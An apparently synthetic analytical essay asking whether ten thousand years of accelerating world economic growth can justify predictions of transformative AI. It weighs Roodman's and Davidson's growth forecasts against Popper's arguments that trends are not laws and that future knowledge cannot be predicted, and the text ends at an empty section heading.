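# Can long-run growth trends justify predictions about transformative AI?

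## What is being predicted and what counts as a trend

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that people produce. Most economists study it over years or decades. A smaller group studies it over thousands of years and has mainly found that the world economy tended to grow faster as it became larger. Some writers extend that pattern into the future, or build on economic models that explain it, and conclude that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring faster growth this century than any on record. Critics reply that even a long record of past growth is not enough to predict future growth.

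The economist David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, set out the pattern for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while ancient doublings took centuries or millennia. Turned into an argument about AI, the reasoning runs like this:

1. For about ten thousand years, world output has grown faster as it has grown larger.
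2. Extending that pattern gives growth of more than 30% a year within a few decades.
3. AI is the only plausible cause of growth that fast.
4. So transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, is probably near.

Few people defend all four steps in exactly this form, but the economist Robin Hanson came close in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He estimated that the economy doubled nine times under hunting and gathering, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next jump in growth is already overdue. If the better comparison is with animal brains, which doubled sixteen times before humans appeared, the jump should come by about 2075. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each a small part of a rich economy, so even a spectacular advance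 in one of them would barely raise total output. Wages take about two-thirds of income, so Hanson thought the jump would have to come from something that replaced or greatly improved human labour, and his candidate was machine intelligence. Three eras is a small sample, and Hanson thought it foolish to expect every past pattern to continue, though also foolish to ignore them.

Roodman's version is looser. If the long-run patterns continue, some sort of economic explosion will follow, and AI is "the most plausible channel".

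Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), also written for Open Philanthropy, uses the growth record for a more modest purpose. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had already estimated, largely from the computing power needed to match a human brain, that transformative AI had about an even chance of arriving by 2050. Davidson asked whether economics gave a good reason to reject that estimate. For this purpose, he only had to show that the growth record doesn't rule out fast growth, which is much easier than showing that fast growth is coming.

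The claim that AI is the *only* plausible cause is too strong. Davidson also lists computer emulations of whole human brains, artificial wombs, genetic engineering, and most people simply deciding to have as many children as they can. In the blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson warns that anyone can think up thousands of feedback loops that might speed up growth, but history contains perhaps five large jumps, so being able to imagine a loop is very weak evidence that it will cause one. Hanson makes an exception for machine workers because factories can already double their physical capital within weeks or months, and are held back by the slow supply of people to work with it. This is a reason to call AI the most likely cause, which is probably enough for the argument.

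### What the terms measure

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. As Davidson (2021) explains in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, it also equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, because all the money spent on goods and services becomes somebody's income. So GWP can double because there are twice as many people, or because the same number of people are twice as rich. Through most of history, it grew mainly because there were more people.

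GWP becomes an awkward measure in the scenarios that make the forecasts interesting. The economist Anton Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's work, asked "growth in what?" and pointed out that economists defined GWP from a human point of view. If machines make most things, many of them for other machines, it isn't obvious what the total should include. Roodman raises the possibility that a future accounting would include the welfare of artificial minds, which might vastly outnumber people.

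Transformative AI has two definitions in this literature. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, explains it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. To show the scale, he uses six measures of human power and well-being, on which the industrial revolution had a far larger effect than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. Cotra's definition, AI that drives growth in gross world product (GWP) to roughly 20–30% a year, is narrower and easier to check.

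Explosive growth usually means growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, tightens this by requiring output in some year to exceed 130% of its previous annual peak. Without that requirement, a world that lost half its output in a disaster and rebuilt quickly would qualify.

Under Cotra's definition, AI is transformative if it causes growth to pass 30%, so the last step of the argument is nearly automatic. Muehlhauser's definition also allows AI to be transformative without such growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, in which growth stays at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone. That AI would have transformed the world, but no one could have predicted it from GWP growth. A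 forecast of ordinary growth therefore doesn't rule out transformative AI.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same, so it always takes the same time to double. At a yearly rate *g*, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. Output doubles in 35 years at 2% growth, in a little over 23 years at 3%, and in about two years and eight months at 30%. Ten years of 30% growth multiplies output almost fourteenfold, which would take about 130 years at 2%. Davidson illustrates a tenfold speed-up with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

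Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises, so that each doubling tends to take less time than the one before. The version that matters most here is hyperbolic growth, where the rate depends on the level of output *y*:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential at a constant rate. If *B* is above zero, every doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^*B* and shortens the next doubling by the same factor. If *B* = 1 and the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5, and the infinite series adds up to 200 years. No real economy can pass every finite limit on output by that date, so a hyperbolic curve must stop describing the economy before then. The dispute is over whether it fails before or after growth reaches 30%. Other superexponential curves rise without limit but never reach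 infinity, so acceleration alone doesn't imply infinite output by a finite date.

### Two records that point different ways

Frontier growth is growth in output per person in the richest and most technologically advanced economies. Economists usually use the United States as the example. Growth there has been about 2% a year for 150 years. On a logarithmic scale, American output per person since 1870 is close to a straight line, broken mainly by the Depression of the 1930s. If anything, growth has slowed a little over the past two decades.

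Over the past ten thousand years, GWP growth has accelerated. According to Davidson, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so a third, to 30%, might take only decades. These figures come from the data series in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which gives the following average rates.

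| Period | GWP growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BCE | 0.035% | about 2,000 years |
| 1000–1100 CE | 0.31% | about 220 years |
| 1400–1500 | 0.37% | about 190 years |
| 1600–1700 | 0.13% | about 550 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | about 80 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 15 years |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |

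Growth clearly accelerated, but Davidson's last date is wrong on these numbers. Growth averaged 2.1% a year from 1870 to 1913 and 2.2% from 1913 to 1940, and it first passed 3% after 1950. It peaked at about 5% in the 1960s, and the three thresholds don't show the roughly sixty years without further acceleration since then. The latest figures fit the same plateau. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports the International Monetary Fund's estimates as 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027.

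The older rows are also less reliable than the newer ones. For the distant past, Roodman multiplied rough population estimates by an assumed income per person close to subsistence, about $400 a year in 1990 dollars, and he interpolated most incomes before 1500.

Both records can be accurate because they measure different things. GWP growth is the sum of frontier growth, catch-up by poorer countries and population growth. Catch-up and population growth pushed the total well above 2% in the twentieth century, but both should fade. World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, and catch-up growth ends once a country reaches the frontier. The ordinary expectation, which Roodman states before challenging it, is therefore that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

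The period of steady growth is a short part of a longer record, though. Roodman uses France to represent the frontier over the very long run. French output per person was the same in 1700 as in 1500, grew by about 1% a year between 1820 and 1870, and grew faster after that. A forecaster in 1870 with accurate data would have had good reason to call frontier growth superexponential.

### Curves, causes and conditions

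People who disagree about these records are often making different kinds of forecast. One kind fits a curve to past data and extends it. Roodman's curve, fitted to the GWP series, reaches infinity in 2047. A fitted curve gives dates and can be compared with later data, but it doesn't explain why the pattern should hold. The loosest reason offered is a supposed property of technology itself. According to the historical critique *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman treats exponential progress as beyond doubt and attributes it partly to a logic that technology follows on its own.

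Another method is to model the causes. An economist writes down how labour, machines and technology produce output, and how output adds to the stock of each, then works out the growth that results. Such a model can explain why a trend stopped, for example because one of its causes stopped. Roodman defends the fitted curve partly by arguing that it is a special case of the equations economists already use in such models. But *Explosive growth from AI automation* warns that predictions of 30% growth apply these models far outside the conditions in which anybody has seen them work.

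A conditional prediction is only about what follows if something happens. RAND, the American research institute, compared a world where AI stays a tool under human direction with one where it acts alone and can completely replace human workers. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in the second. The researchers offered this as an upper bound and did not claim that such systems would arrive. The figure is also far below 30%, so people who accept the condition can still disagree about the result.

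Davidson gave more than a 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time for explosive growth by 2100, and more than a one-in-three chance that such growth would occur if it did. Multiplying these gives at least a 10% chance of explosive growth by then. A growth model helps estimate only the second probability, so the first has to come from evidence about AI.

The four-step argument draws on all of these methods, and it is weakest where it combines them. It takes its date from a curve that doesn't include AI, then relies on causal models for AI's role, though those models don't give a date. Someone could connect the two by arguing that a larger world economy funds more research, which leads to capable AI. But that is a causal claim, and the fit of the curve doesn't establish it.

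The philosopher Karl Popper objected to predicting the future from historical trends, because trends are not laws and nobody can predict today what people will only discover tomorrow. Roodman and others in the long-run tradition think ten thousand years of acceleration are too much evidence to set aside. Davidson and many growth theorists rely more on what standard models imply once machines can replace labour. Their opponents expect a few tasks that resist automation, or the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, to keep growth near its present rate or let it rise slowly. Historians and economists also disagree about whether the past contains one accelerating process or a few separate jumps. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the economist Daron Acemoglu at one end of the range of forecasts, with AI adding less than 2% to American output in total over ten years,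 and growth above 30% a year at the other.

Predicting that growth will stay at 2% also extends a trend. The prediction uses a shorter but much better record, which is a fair reason to prefer it for the next decade or so, as Davidson does. It has no special advantage for 2100. Most of the models Davidson found behind forecasts that far out assume that technology will advance at a constant rate, so their steady growth comes from assuming that the recent trend continues.

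## Popper's argument that trends are not laws

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher best known for the idea that a theory is scientific only if some test could prove it wrong. He made his case against predicting history in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which began as a paper in 1936 and became a book in 1957. He dedicated it to those who had died because of "the fascist and communist belief in Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". Popper had briefly been drawn to communism himself. In *The Lesson of this Century*, a book of interviews, he described the belief that history must end in socialism as a trap, because it implies that everyone has a duty to help socialism along and that whoever resists shares the blame for the violence.

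Popper used "historicism" to mean the view that social science exists mainly to predict the course of history, and that it can do so by finding the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends that underlie it. An economist who extrapolates ten thousand years of growth to predict when growth will explode looks at first sight like a historicist.

### Laws, trends and the conditions behind them

Popper makes this argument in sections 27 and 28 of the book. By his definition, a law is a universal statement, true everywhere and always when its conditions are met, while a trend is a pattern in what happened at a particular time and place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that the difference is logical, since a statement about a trend reports a particular fact, however many centuries the trend lasted. For example, "Every thread of this kind breaks under more than a pound" applies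 even to threads that nobody has made yet, whereas "World output grew faster as it grew larger" describes only one planet over one period.

Popper uses a broken thread as an example in a passage that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes at length. Explaining why the thread broke requires two laws: every thread of a given structure has a weight above which it breaks, and for this thread's structure that weight is one pound. It also requires two particular facts, which Popper calls initial conditions: the thread has that structure, and somebody hung two pounds on it. Together, the laws and facts imply that the thread breaks. The laws alone imply only that if anyone hangs more than a pound on such a thread, it will break. Popper thought most scientific predictions are conditional in this way. He called a forecast of history with no conditions attached a prophecy.

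A trend can't replace the laws in this example. Human society is a process that has run only once, and scientists can take a proposed law seriously only after testing it on new instances. Popper wrote that even the most careful study of one caterpillar will not help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. Roodman's series for world output is very long, but it records only one economy, and a curve drawn through it summarises what that economy did. Popper's comparison is also a problem for people who expect growth to stay at 2%, since someone who had recorded weeks of a caterpillar's steady growth would not expect a butterfly either.

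A trend's long record does little to justify predicting that it will continue. In *In Defense of Developmental Sociology*, a critique of Popper's book, the sociologist Eric Dunning reports Popper's warning that a trend may last for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Popper's example was population growth, whose long rise ended eleven years after his book came out.

Popper accepted that trends exist and that people can sometimes explain them. Explaining a trend means naming the laws at work and the conditions that keep it going. The trend lasts only as long as those conditions do, and some of the conditions may themselves be trends. An *absolute trend* is one that people treat as though it depended on no conditions. His example was the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill's belief in a general tendency towards a better and happier state. Popper called treating trends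 as unconditional "the central mistake of historicism", because it leads people to read a description of the past as a prophecy.

Popper's economic example was the trend Marx had described towards the accumulation of means of production, such as machines and factories. Popper thought that nobody should expect this trend to continue in a rapidly shrinking population, and that a population might shrink for reasons unrelated to economics. To find out what a trend depends on, he recommended trying to imagine the conditions under which it would disappear. He thought the historicist "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change", despite liking to accuse other people of being unable to imagine change.

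The exercise can be applied to both growth records. On one common account, the long acceleration happened because more output fed more people, who had more ideas. It would stop if families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which happened in rich countries from the late nineteenth century. The steady 2% growth of the richest economies has depended partly on a growing number of researchers. It could end if that number stopped growing, or if machines began to do the research.

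Some forecasters attach a condition to their predictions, but it adds very little. Roodman wrote that some sort of economic explosion will follow if the long-run patterns continue, a condition that mostly restates the trend. In Popper's example, anyone can check the thread and the weight before the thread breaks. But forecasters can only wait to see whether a pattern of growth will continue, unless they first work out what it depends on.

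### Why astronomers can predict eclipses

Popper argued that astronomers' ability to predict eclipses centuries ahead does not show, as historicists might claim, that sociologists can predict revolutions. An eclipse forecast only looks unconditional. Astronomers derive it from laws, plus the information that the conditions for applying those laws hold and will go on holding. This works over long periods only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system fits that description because there is so much empty space around it, but society and most natural systems do not.

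In the preface to the 1957 book, Popper wrote that his argument is compatible with testing economic theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, naimisha_forest points out that Peter Turchin's cliodynamics, the mathematical study of how societies change, also fits Popper's rules. Turchin and his colleagues look for general principles, then build and test models based on them, and Turchin says they make no unconditional predictions.

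In the preface, Popper wrote that the book had shown historicism to be "a poor method" but had not refuted it. He thought the refutation came from a later argument, that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge. So by his own account, confusing trends with laws is bad practice, but pointing out the confusion does not prove that history is unpredictable.

### Masrani and Daniel on climate and AI

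Social scientists used Popper's argument against forecasters long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Theories of Industrial Society* (1971), the sociologist John Goldthorpe used it against the futurologists of the 1960s. Among other things, he complained that a British research committee on the next thirty years had almost reduced the study of the future to projecting trends, which left out whatever people might change by large-scale political action. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, applied Popper's argument to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people will transcend the limits of their bodies and brains. Perone objected to futurists presenting this prediction as science based on supposed exponential laws, but not to the prediction itself.

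The fullest version of this argument is in Vaden Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021). Longtermism is the view that improving the very distant future is among the most important things people can do, and many longtermists worry about advanced AI. Masrani had used Popper's ideas to criticize longtermists in an earlier essay, and Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied on an internet forum.

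According to Masrani's summary, Daniel replied that astronomers and climate scientists do make some successful long-run predictions, so the question is whether the predictions longtermists need are also feasible. Daniel saw no reason why longtermists couldn't also predict what will happen under certain conditions. Daniel thought that forecasting the arrival of dangerous AI may be harder than forecasting the climate of 2100, but only by degree, since forecasters combine laws with trends in both cases. They can work out how warm the Earth would become if current data were projected forward, or what a computer as powerful as the brain would cost if Moore's law continued, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years.

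Daniel also thought that Popper used "predict" in a technical sense that matters little for decisions. Economic and technological development are unpredictable in that sense, but nobody concludes that governments should ignore them. The uncertain risks may matter most, since a good forecast of warming by 2100 is not much use if AI kills everyone in 2050.

Masrani answered that climate forecasts differ in kind from AI forecasts, because climate scientists rely on laws and AI forecasters only on trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, which is why astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Climate scientists use the greenhouse effect and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which implies that warmer air can hold more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas. Trends can stop, so if a child grows one foot in the first year and two feet in the second, it would be silly to forecast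 a height of fifty feet at age fifty. Masrani accepted some extrapolation but objected to extending trends arbitrarily far. He also rejected long-term predictions about the future of the species, and gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a "completely nonsensical" prediction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

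Masrani is right about the physics. Historians of science usually credit John Tyndall with proving the greenhouse effect in 1859, and physicists can test it in a laboratory without knowing the climate's history. Nobody has a law like that for the arrival of transformative AI. The closest are scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the computing power used to train it. Researchers can test these on new models, so they are more like Popper's laws than the growth of world output is. But they predict error rates, and inferring whether or when a machine could replace a scientist requires a further argument.

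But a forecast of the temperature in 2100 requires, besides physics, an estimate of how much carbon dioxide will be in the air by then, which depends on population, income, energy technology and politics. Masrani's footnotes put the concentration at about 315 parts per million in 1959 and about 390 in 2011. Extending those two readings to 2100 gives about 520 with a straight line and about 560 with steady percentage growth. Neither calculation allows for cheaper solar panels or a ban on coal. Climate scientists therefore usually work with several emissions scenarios and estimate the warming for each. Each estimate is a conditional prediction of the sort that Popper allowed.

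Masrani partly concedes the point in an appendix that draws on the statistician Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*. He fully accepts that the greenhouse effect exists and that more greenhouse gas means more warming. But he thinks a lack of information makes many forecasts for eighty or a hundred years ahead "meaningless". He quotes Silver on a 2008 survey in which only 19% of climate scientists thought that models did a good job of projecting sea-level rise fifty years ahead. This makes his position more consistent, but it also weakens the contrast he started from, because a climate forecast for a given date now looks much more like an AI forecast for a given date.

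Daniel therefore seems to be right about the structure. In both fields, researchers work out what would follow from a condition, and someone then has to predict whether the condition will come about. A climate model gives the warming for a given path of emissions, and a growth model gives the growth rate if machines can replace workers. But both parts are much weaker for growth. Growth theorists have never seen an economy that runs on machine labour, so they have nothing like Tyndall's experiments to rely on. Forecasting when someone will invent a technology is also much harder than forecasting how much coal people will burn.

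The claim that an AGI forecast is nonsensical doesn't follow from this argument. If trends aren't laws, a forecast that rests only on a trend is poorly supported, but it can still be meaningful and true. The same reasoning supports the opposite forecast, that nobody will build AGI within fifty years, no better. Masrani could have objected instead that AGI forecasts state no conditions. That objection would often be fair, and forecasters could address it. To call the forecasts nonsensical, he needs Popper's other argument, about knowledge.

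Popper had an answer to Daniel's point about decisions. He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which means pursuing one specific goal at a time, watching for unintended effects and correcting them. This doesn't require knowing the distant future. The approach is sensible for schools or taxes, but weaker for a disaster that leaves nobody alive to make corrections, such as Daniel's example of AI killing everyone in 2050. Someone who takes that danger seriously therefore has a reason to want forecasts, even bad ones.

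### Objections from philosophers and sociologists

In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, Herbert Marcuse (1959) reviewed Popper's book and repeatedly asked who had ever held the theory it attacked. Often he couldn't find anyone. He also wrote that the name "historicism" was confusing, because philosophers already used it for schools that stress how unique each culture is, which is nearly the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Richard Hudelson argued in 1980 that Marx did not confuse trends with laws in the way Popper suggested.

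The same complaint applies to the AI debate. Daniel wrote "if Moore's Law continued", and Davidson gives probabilities. Neither claims that history has a destination. Masrani attributes to longtermists a "Law of Inevitable Technological Progress", but the phrase is his and he quotes nobody who states it. Popper's argument applies better to Mustafa Suleyman, who treats exponential progress as beyond doubt. It therefore weakens the confident public version of the AI forecast more than the careful one.

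Other critics challenged the distinction itself, including Peter Urbach in his 1978 paper *Is any of Popper's arguments against historicism valid?* One objection is that a hypothesis about a single process can fail a test, since the process keeps producing new data. Popper anticipated this objection and accepted it in part. Someone who in 1960 expected growth to keep accelerating has been wrong so far, so the hypothesis was testable. But passing such a test would show only that the trend had lasted a little longer, not what the trend depends on, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

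Dunning objected to the idea that history is unique. No two drops of water are identical either, and by one account the universe is a single unrepeated process, yet astronomers find regularities among stars because the concept "star" covers many cases. Sociologists can do the same with feudal societies or industrial nation-states. Popper had argued that historical parallels always involve very different circumstances, citing the tyrannies of ancient Greece and of modern times. Dunning thought this example favoured Popper's argument, and that a fairer test would compare modern tyrannies with one another.

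This is a good objection, and it helps economists a lot. Dozens of countries have industrialised, so a claim about how poor countries catch up with rich ones has many instances, even if the later countries copied the earlier ones. The objection doesn't help much with the claim that matters most here, that world growth speeds up as the world economy gets larger, because there is only one world economy. Dunning's own view of historical stages is also weaker than a forecaster would like. He held that a later stage requires certain earlier ones, but that an earlier stage need not lead to the later one. On that view industry could not have come before farming, but we can't infer from it what comes after industry.

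Dunning also found a gap in Popper's logic. If a process is unique and nobody can test a law about it, then nobody knows whether it follows a law. Popper concluded that no such law exists, though he had admitted that someone might hit on a true one by luck. Hudelson similarly objected that Popper never showed that laws of social development can't exist or that people can't know them. So the lack of a known law of accelerating growth is no evidence that growth won't accelerate.

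The most useful criticism came from Dunning, who thought that people may extend a trend when they have reason to believe that whatever maintains it will last. Popper could hardly disagree, since this follows from his own account of explained trends. He also allows in section 28 that one trend may keep another going, though Dunning accused him of forgetting this. Most explanations of accelerating growth work this way, with rising population and a rising stock of ideas each supporting the other.

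Predictions from physical laws also depend on conditions that last. In a footnote, Masrani lists what astronomers must assume in their long-range forecasts, including that no asteroid hits Halley's Comet, that the Sun doesn't explode, and that aliens don't destroy Uranus. A forecast of the comet therefore rests on laws and assumed conditions, as does a forecast from an explained trend, but the astronomers have much better laws and much better reasons to think that nothing will interfere. Daniel is right that the difference is one of degree, even if a very large one, when a trend has an explanation. Masrani is right that it is a difference of kind when the trend has none, because nobody knows which conditions to watch.

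A milder response is to give up on universal laws of history and look for more limited ones. *An Apologia for Theoretical History In Memory of Sir Karl Raimund Popper* recommends looking for stable combinations of local or "middle-range" laws, and for the boundaries within which a trend or law operates. Much of growth economics already takes this approach, though explosive growth would lie outside those boundaries.

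### What the argument rules out and what it permits

Under Popper's distinction between trends and laws, the second step of the four-step argument for transformative AI does not follow from the first. World output has grown faster as it has grown larger for ten thousand years, but that is not sufficient reason on its own to expect growth above 30% a year. The argument also needs an explanation of the acceleration and grounds for thinking that the explanation still applies. A closer fit or an older data series would provide neither. A forecast of 2% growth until 2100 needs the same support.

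Davidson's more modest argument, that the growth record doesn't rule out explosive growth, is stronger. On Popper's view, a record can't rule that out when the conditions that produced it may change, and AI that could do nearly all human work would change them a great deal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Popper accepted the practical value of observing trends, and a city can reasonably expect next year's traffic to be roughly like this year's. His standard applied to scientific prediction. His argument doesn't give a probability of explosive growth by 2060, but it does suggest what to ask of anyone who offers one.

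Economic models of automation are the clearest case of the kind of prediction Popper permits. "If machines can do all the work that people do, output will grow at such a rate" has the same form as the prediction about the thread. Economists can argue about its assumptions and test some of them where machines have already taken over part of the work. But the claim that AI will be able to do all that work by a certain date depends partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and Popper thought no scientific method could predict those.

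## Whether the growth of knowledge can be predicted

Popper set out his argument about knowledge in five steps in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a social science that predicts history in the way that physics predicts the motion of planets.
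5. So the main aim of the historicists is mistaken, and historicism collapses.

Popper called the second step decisive and thought it was convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He concluded only that we cannot predict history to the extent that new knowledge may influence what happens. For economic growth this limit makes little difference, since most economists think new technology is the main source of long-run growth in income per person.

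### The wheel and the television set

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the second step with a story in *After Virtue*, which Masrani quotes. One of two people in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the forecaster has just invented it by describing it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, since the prediction would have to contain the concept.

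The story works because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing one. That isn't true of many other inventions. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century by describing what it would do, without knowing how to make a set. AGI is more like television, because we can describe it clearly enough, as "a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can do", without knowing how to build it. MacIntyre's argument therefore doesn't show that a forecast of AGI within fifty years is nonsensical, as Masrani claimed it was. The argument does apply to the methods for building AGI, since nobody in 1990 could have forecast the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in any detail without inventing it.

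The main objection in Mises Wire is that Popper's short version is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. A professor could tell a class that nobody will know the answers to the questions they can't answer, but this wouldn't prove that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's sentence doesn't prove that there will be important discoveries that nobody expects. The article accepts that there probably will be, because it has happened so often before, but this is an inference from experience, and Popper had promised a proof by logic alone.

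### The proof in The Open Universe

Popper's longer proof is in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950. He aimed the proof at what he called "scientific" determinism. According to the definition quoted in *Randomness in Quantum Mechanics* (2016), it holds that the future state of any closed physical system can be predicted to any chosen precision, "even from within the system".

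The last four words matter most. Popper wanted a definition of prediction that didn't depend on human psychology, so he thought of predictors as machines. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) describes them as real devices that measure the world, calculate by physical means and then output a forecast. A device like this is itself part of the world, and the difficulty comes when it tries to predict itself. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

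1. Give the machine all the relevant laws and a full description of its own present state, and ask what it will have worked out by noon tomorrow.
2. To answer, it has to work out what its own calculations will produce. Those calculations include the one it is now doing, down to printing the answer.
3. It can't complete this task before the process it is tracing has run its course. The full answer arrives at noon or later, when it is no longer a prediction.

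Popper extended the result to groups. He argued that scientists or machines that share their findings form one larger predictor, so a society can't predict its own future knowledge either.

A forecast can be wrong because it affects what it predicts. If a machine prints "yes" whenever it has forecast that it will print "no", and vice versa, every forecast it makes about its next output will be wrong. Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to prove that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. Like Popper, the physicist David Wolpert later started from the fact that any device for making predictions is a physical object. He proved that no computer, even an infinitely fast one, can correctly predict every system outside itself before the event.

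These limits are real but narrow. Popper's proof shows that no predictor can foresee its own future knowledge *in full*. It leaves open whether a predictor can foresee part of that knowledge, or facts about it such as how much there will be. A mathematician starting a long calculation can't know the answer before finishing, but may be able to estimate how many days it will take. Wolpert's result likewise means that every predictor fails at some predictions, but astronomers can still predict eclipses very well.

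The proof also doesn't cover predictions by an outside observer who is much faster than the system it observes. This exception is little help in forecasting world history, because humanity has no outside observer who could pass on its predictions without becoming part of the system.

The step from unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history has a similar gap. As Mises Wire points out, we may know some of the important developments of the future even if we cannot know all of them. A follower of Popper could answer that an unexpected discovery might upset any particular forecast. This is a fair answer for forecasts that depend heavily on technology, but much weaker for others. *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, one Popper admirer's reply to another, Brett Hall, gives supply and demand as an example of a theory that predicts behaviour even though people keep learning. Its author also predicted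 that Hall would either rebut the argument or publicly change his mind, whatever new ideas he had in the meantime.

### Forecasting the rate without the discoveries

The best reply to Popper is that people can forecast how fast knowledge will grow without knowing what people will discover. An insurance company can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. If discoveries arrive with similar regularity, a forecaster can ignore their content and extrapolate from the past rate.

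Moore's law is the usual example. It began as a forecast by Gordon Moore, later head of the chip-maker Intel, and held for decades, although nobody relying on it in 1975 knew how engineers would make the chips of 2005. But one success could be luck, and people remember Moore's forecast because it succeeded.

Farmer and Lafond ran a much better test in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), while acknowledging that forecasting innovation might seem a contradiction in terms. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and household appliances, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Transistors got about 39% cheaper each year, solar modules about 10% and American milk about 2%.

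For each technology, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be at some date in the past, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost for up to twenty years ahead. Then they compared the forecast with what had happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. Their basic model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the usual yearly change, and *n* is a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year puts the technology on a worse path instead of causing a temporary dip. The model also predicts how wrong the forecasts should be. For a forecast *τ* years ahead that uses *m* past yearly changes, the average squared error should grow in proportion to

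*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*

The first term comes from new shocks that accumulate over time. The second comes from misjudging the trend at the start, which causes a larger error each year. With five past changes, the sum of the two terms is 1.2 at one year and 100 at twenty years, so the typical error, which is the square root of the sum, grows about ninefold.

The real errors grew at nearly this pace, but their squares were about twice as large as the basic model implied, because a good or bad year tended to carry over into the next. Allowing for this made the model match the size and spread of the errors. Farmer and Lafond accepted that trends sometimes break, but found the breaks too small and too rare to make forecasting useless.

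They applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their parameters imply a middle forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to about $1.20. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The range is very wide but still informative, and producing it did not require predicting any invention in solar technology.

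This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast technological progress at all, but it has limits that matter for forecasts of AI and growth. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at the complete record, and dropped thirteen that hadn't clearly improved, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which group a technology would end up in. Every series covers a product that already existed, and the longest forecasts are for twenty years. There was some evidence that, beyond eleven years, progress was slower than the trend implied. The technologies that improved fastest also had the largest random shocks, so their forecasts were the least precise.

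It is also unclear what these trends depend on. Under Wright's law, an alternative to Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. A 2013 study by Béla Nagy and colleagues, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. That makes sense, because both rules imply the same steady fall in cost when production grows at a steady rate. They would differ if production suddenly jumped, for example because factories had been fully automated. A forecaster can't tell from a long record of steady growth which rule would hold then.

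### Why a steady rate needs more researchers

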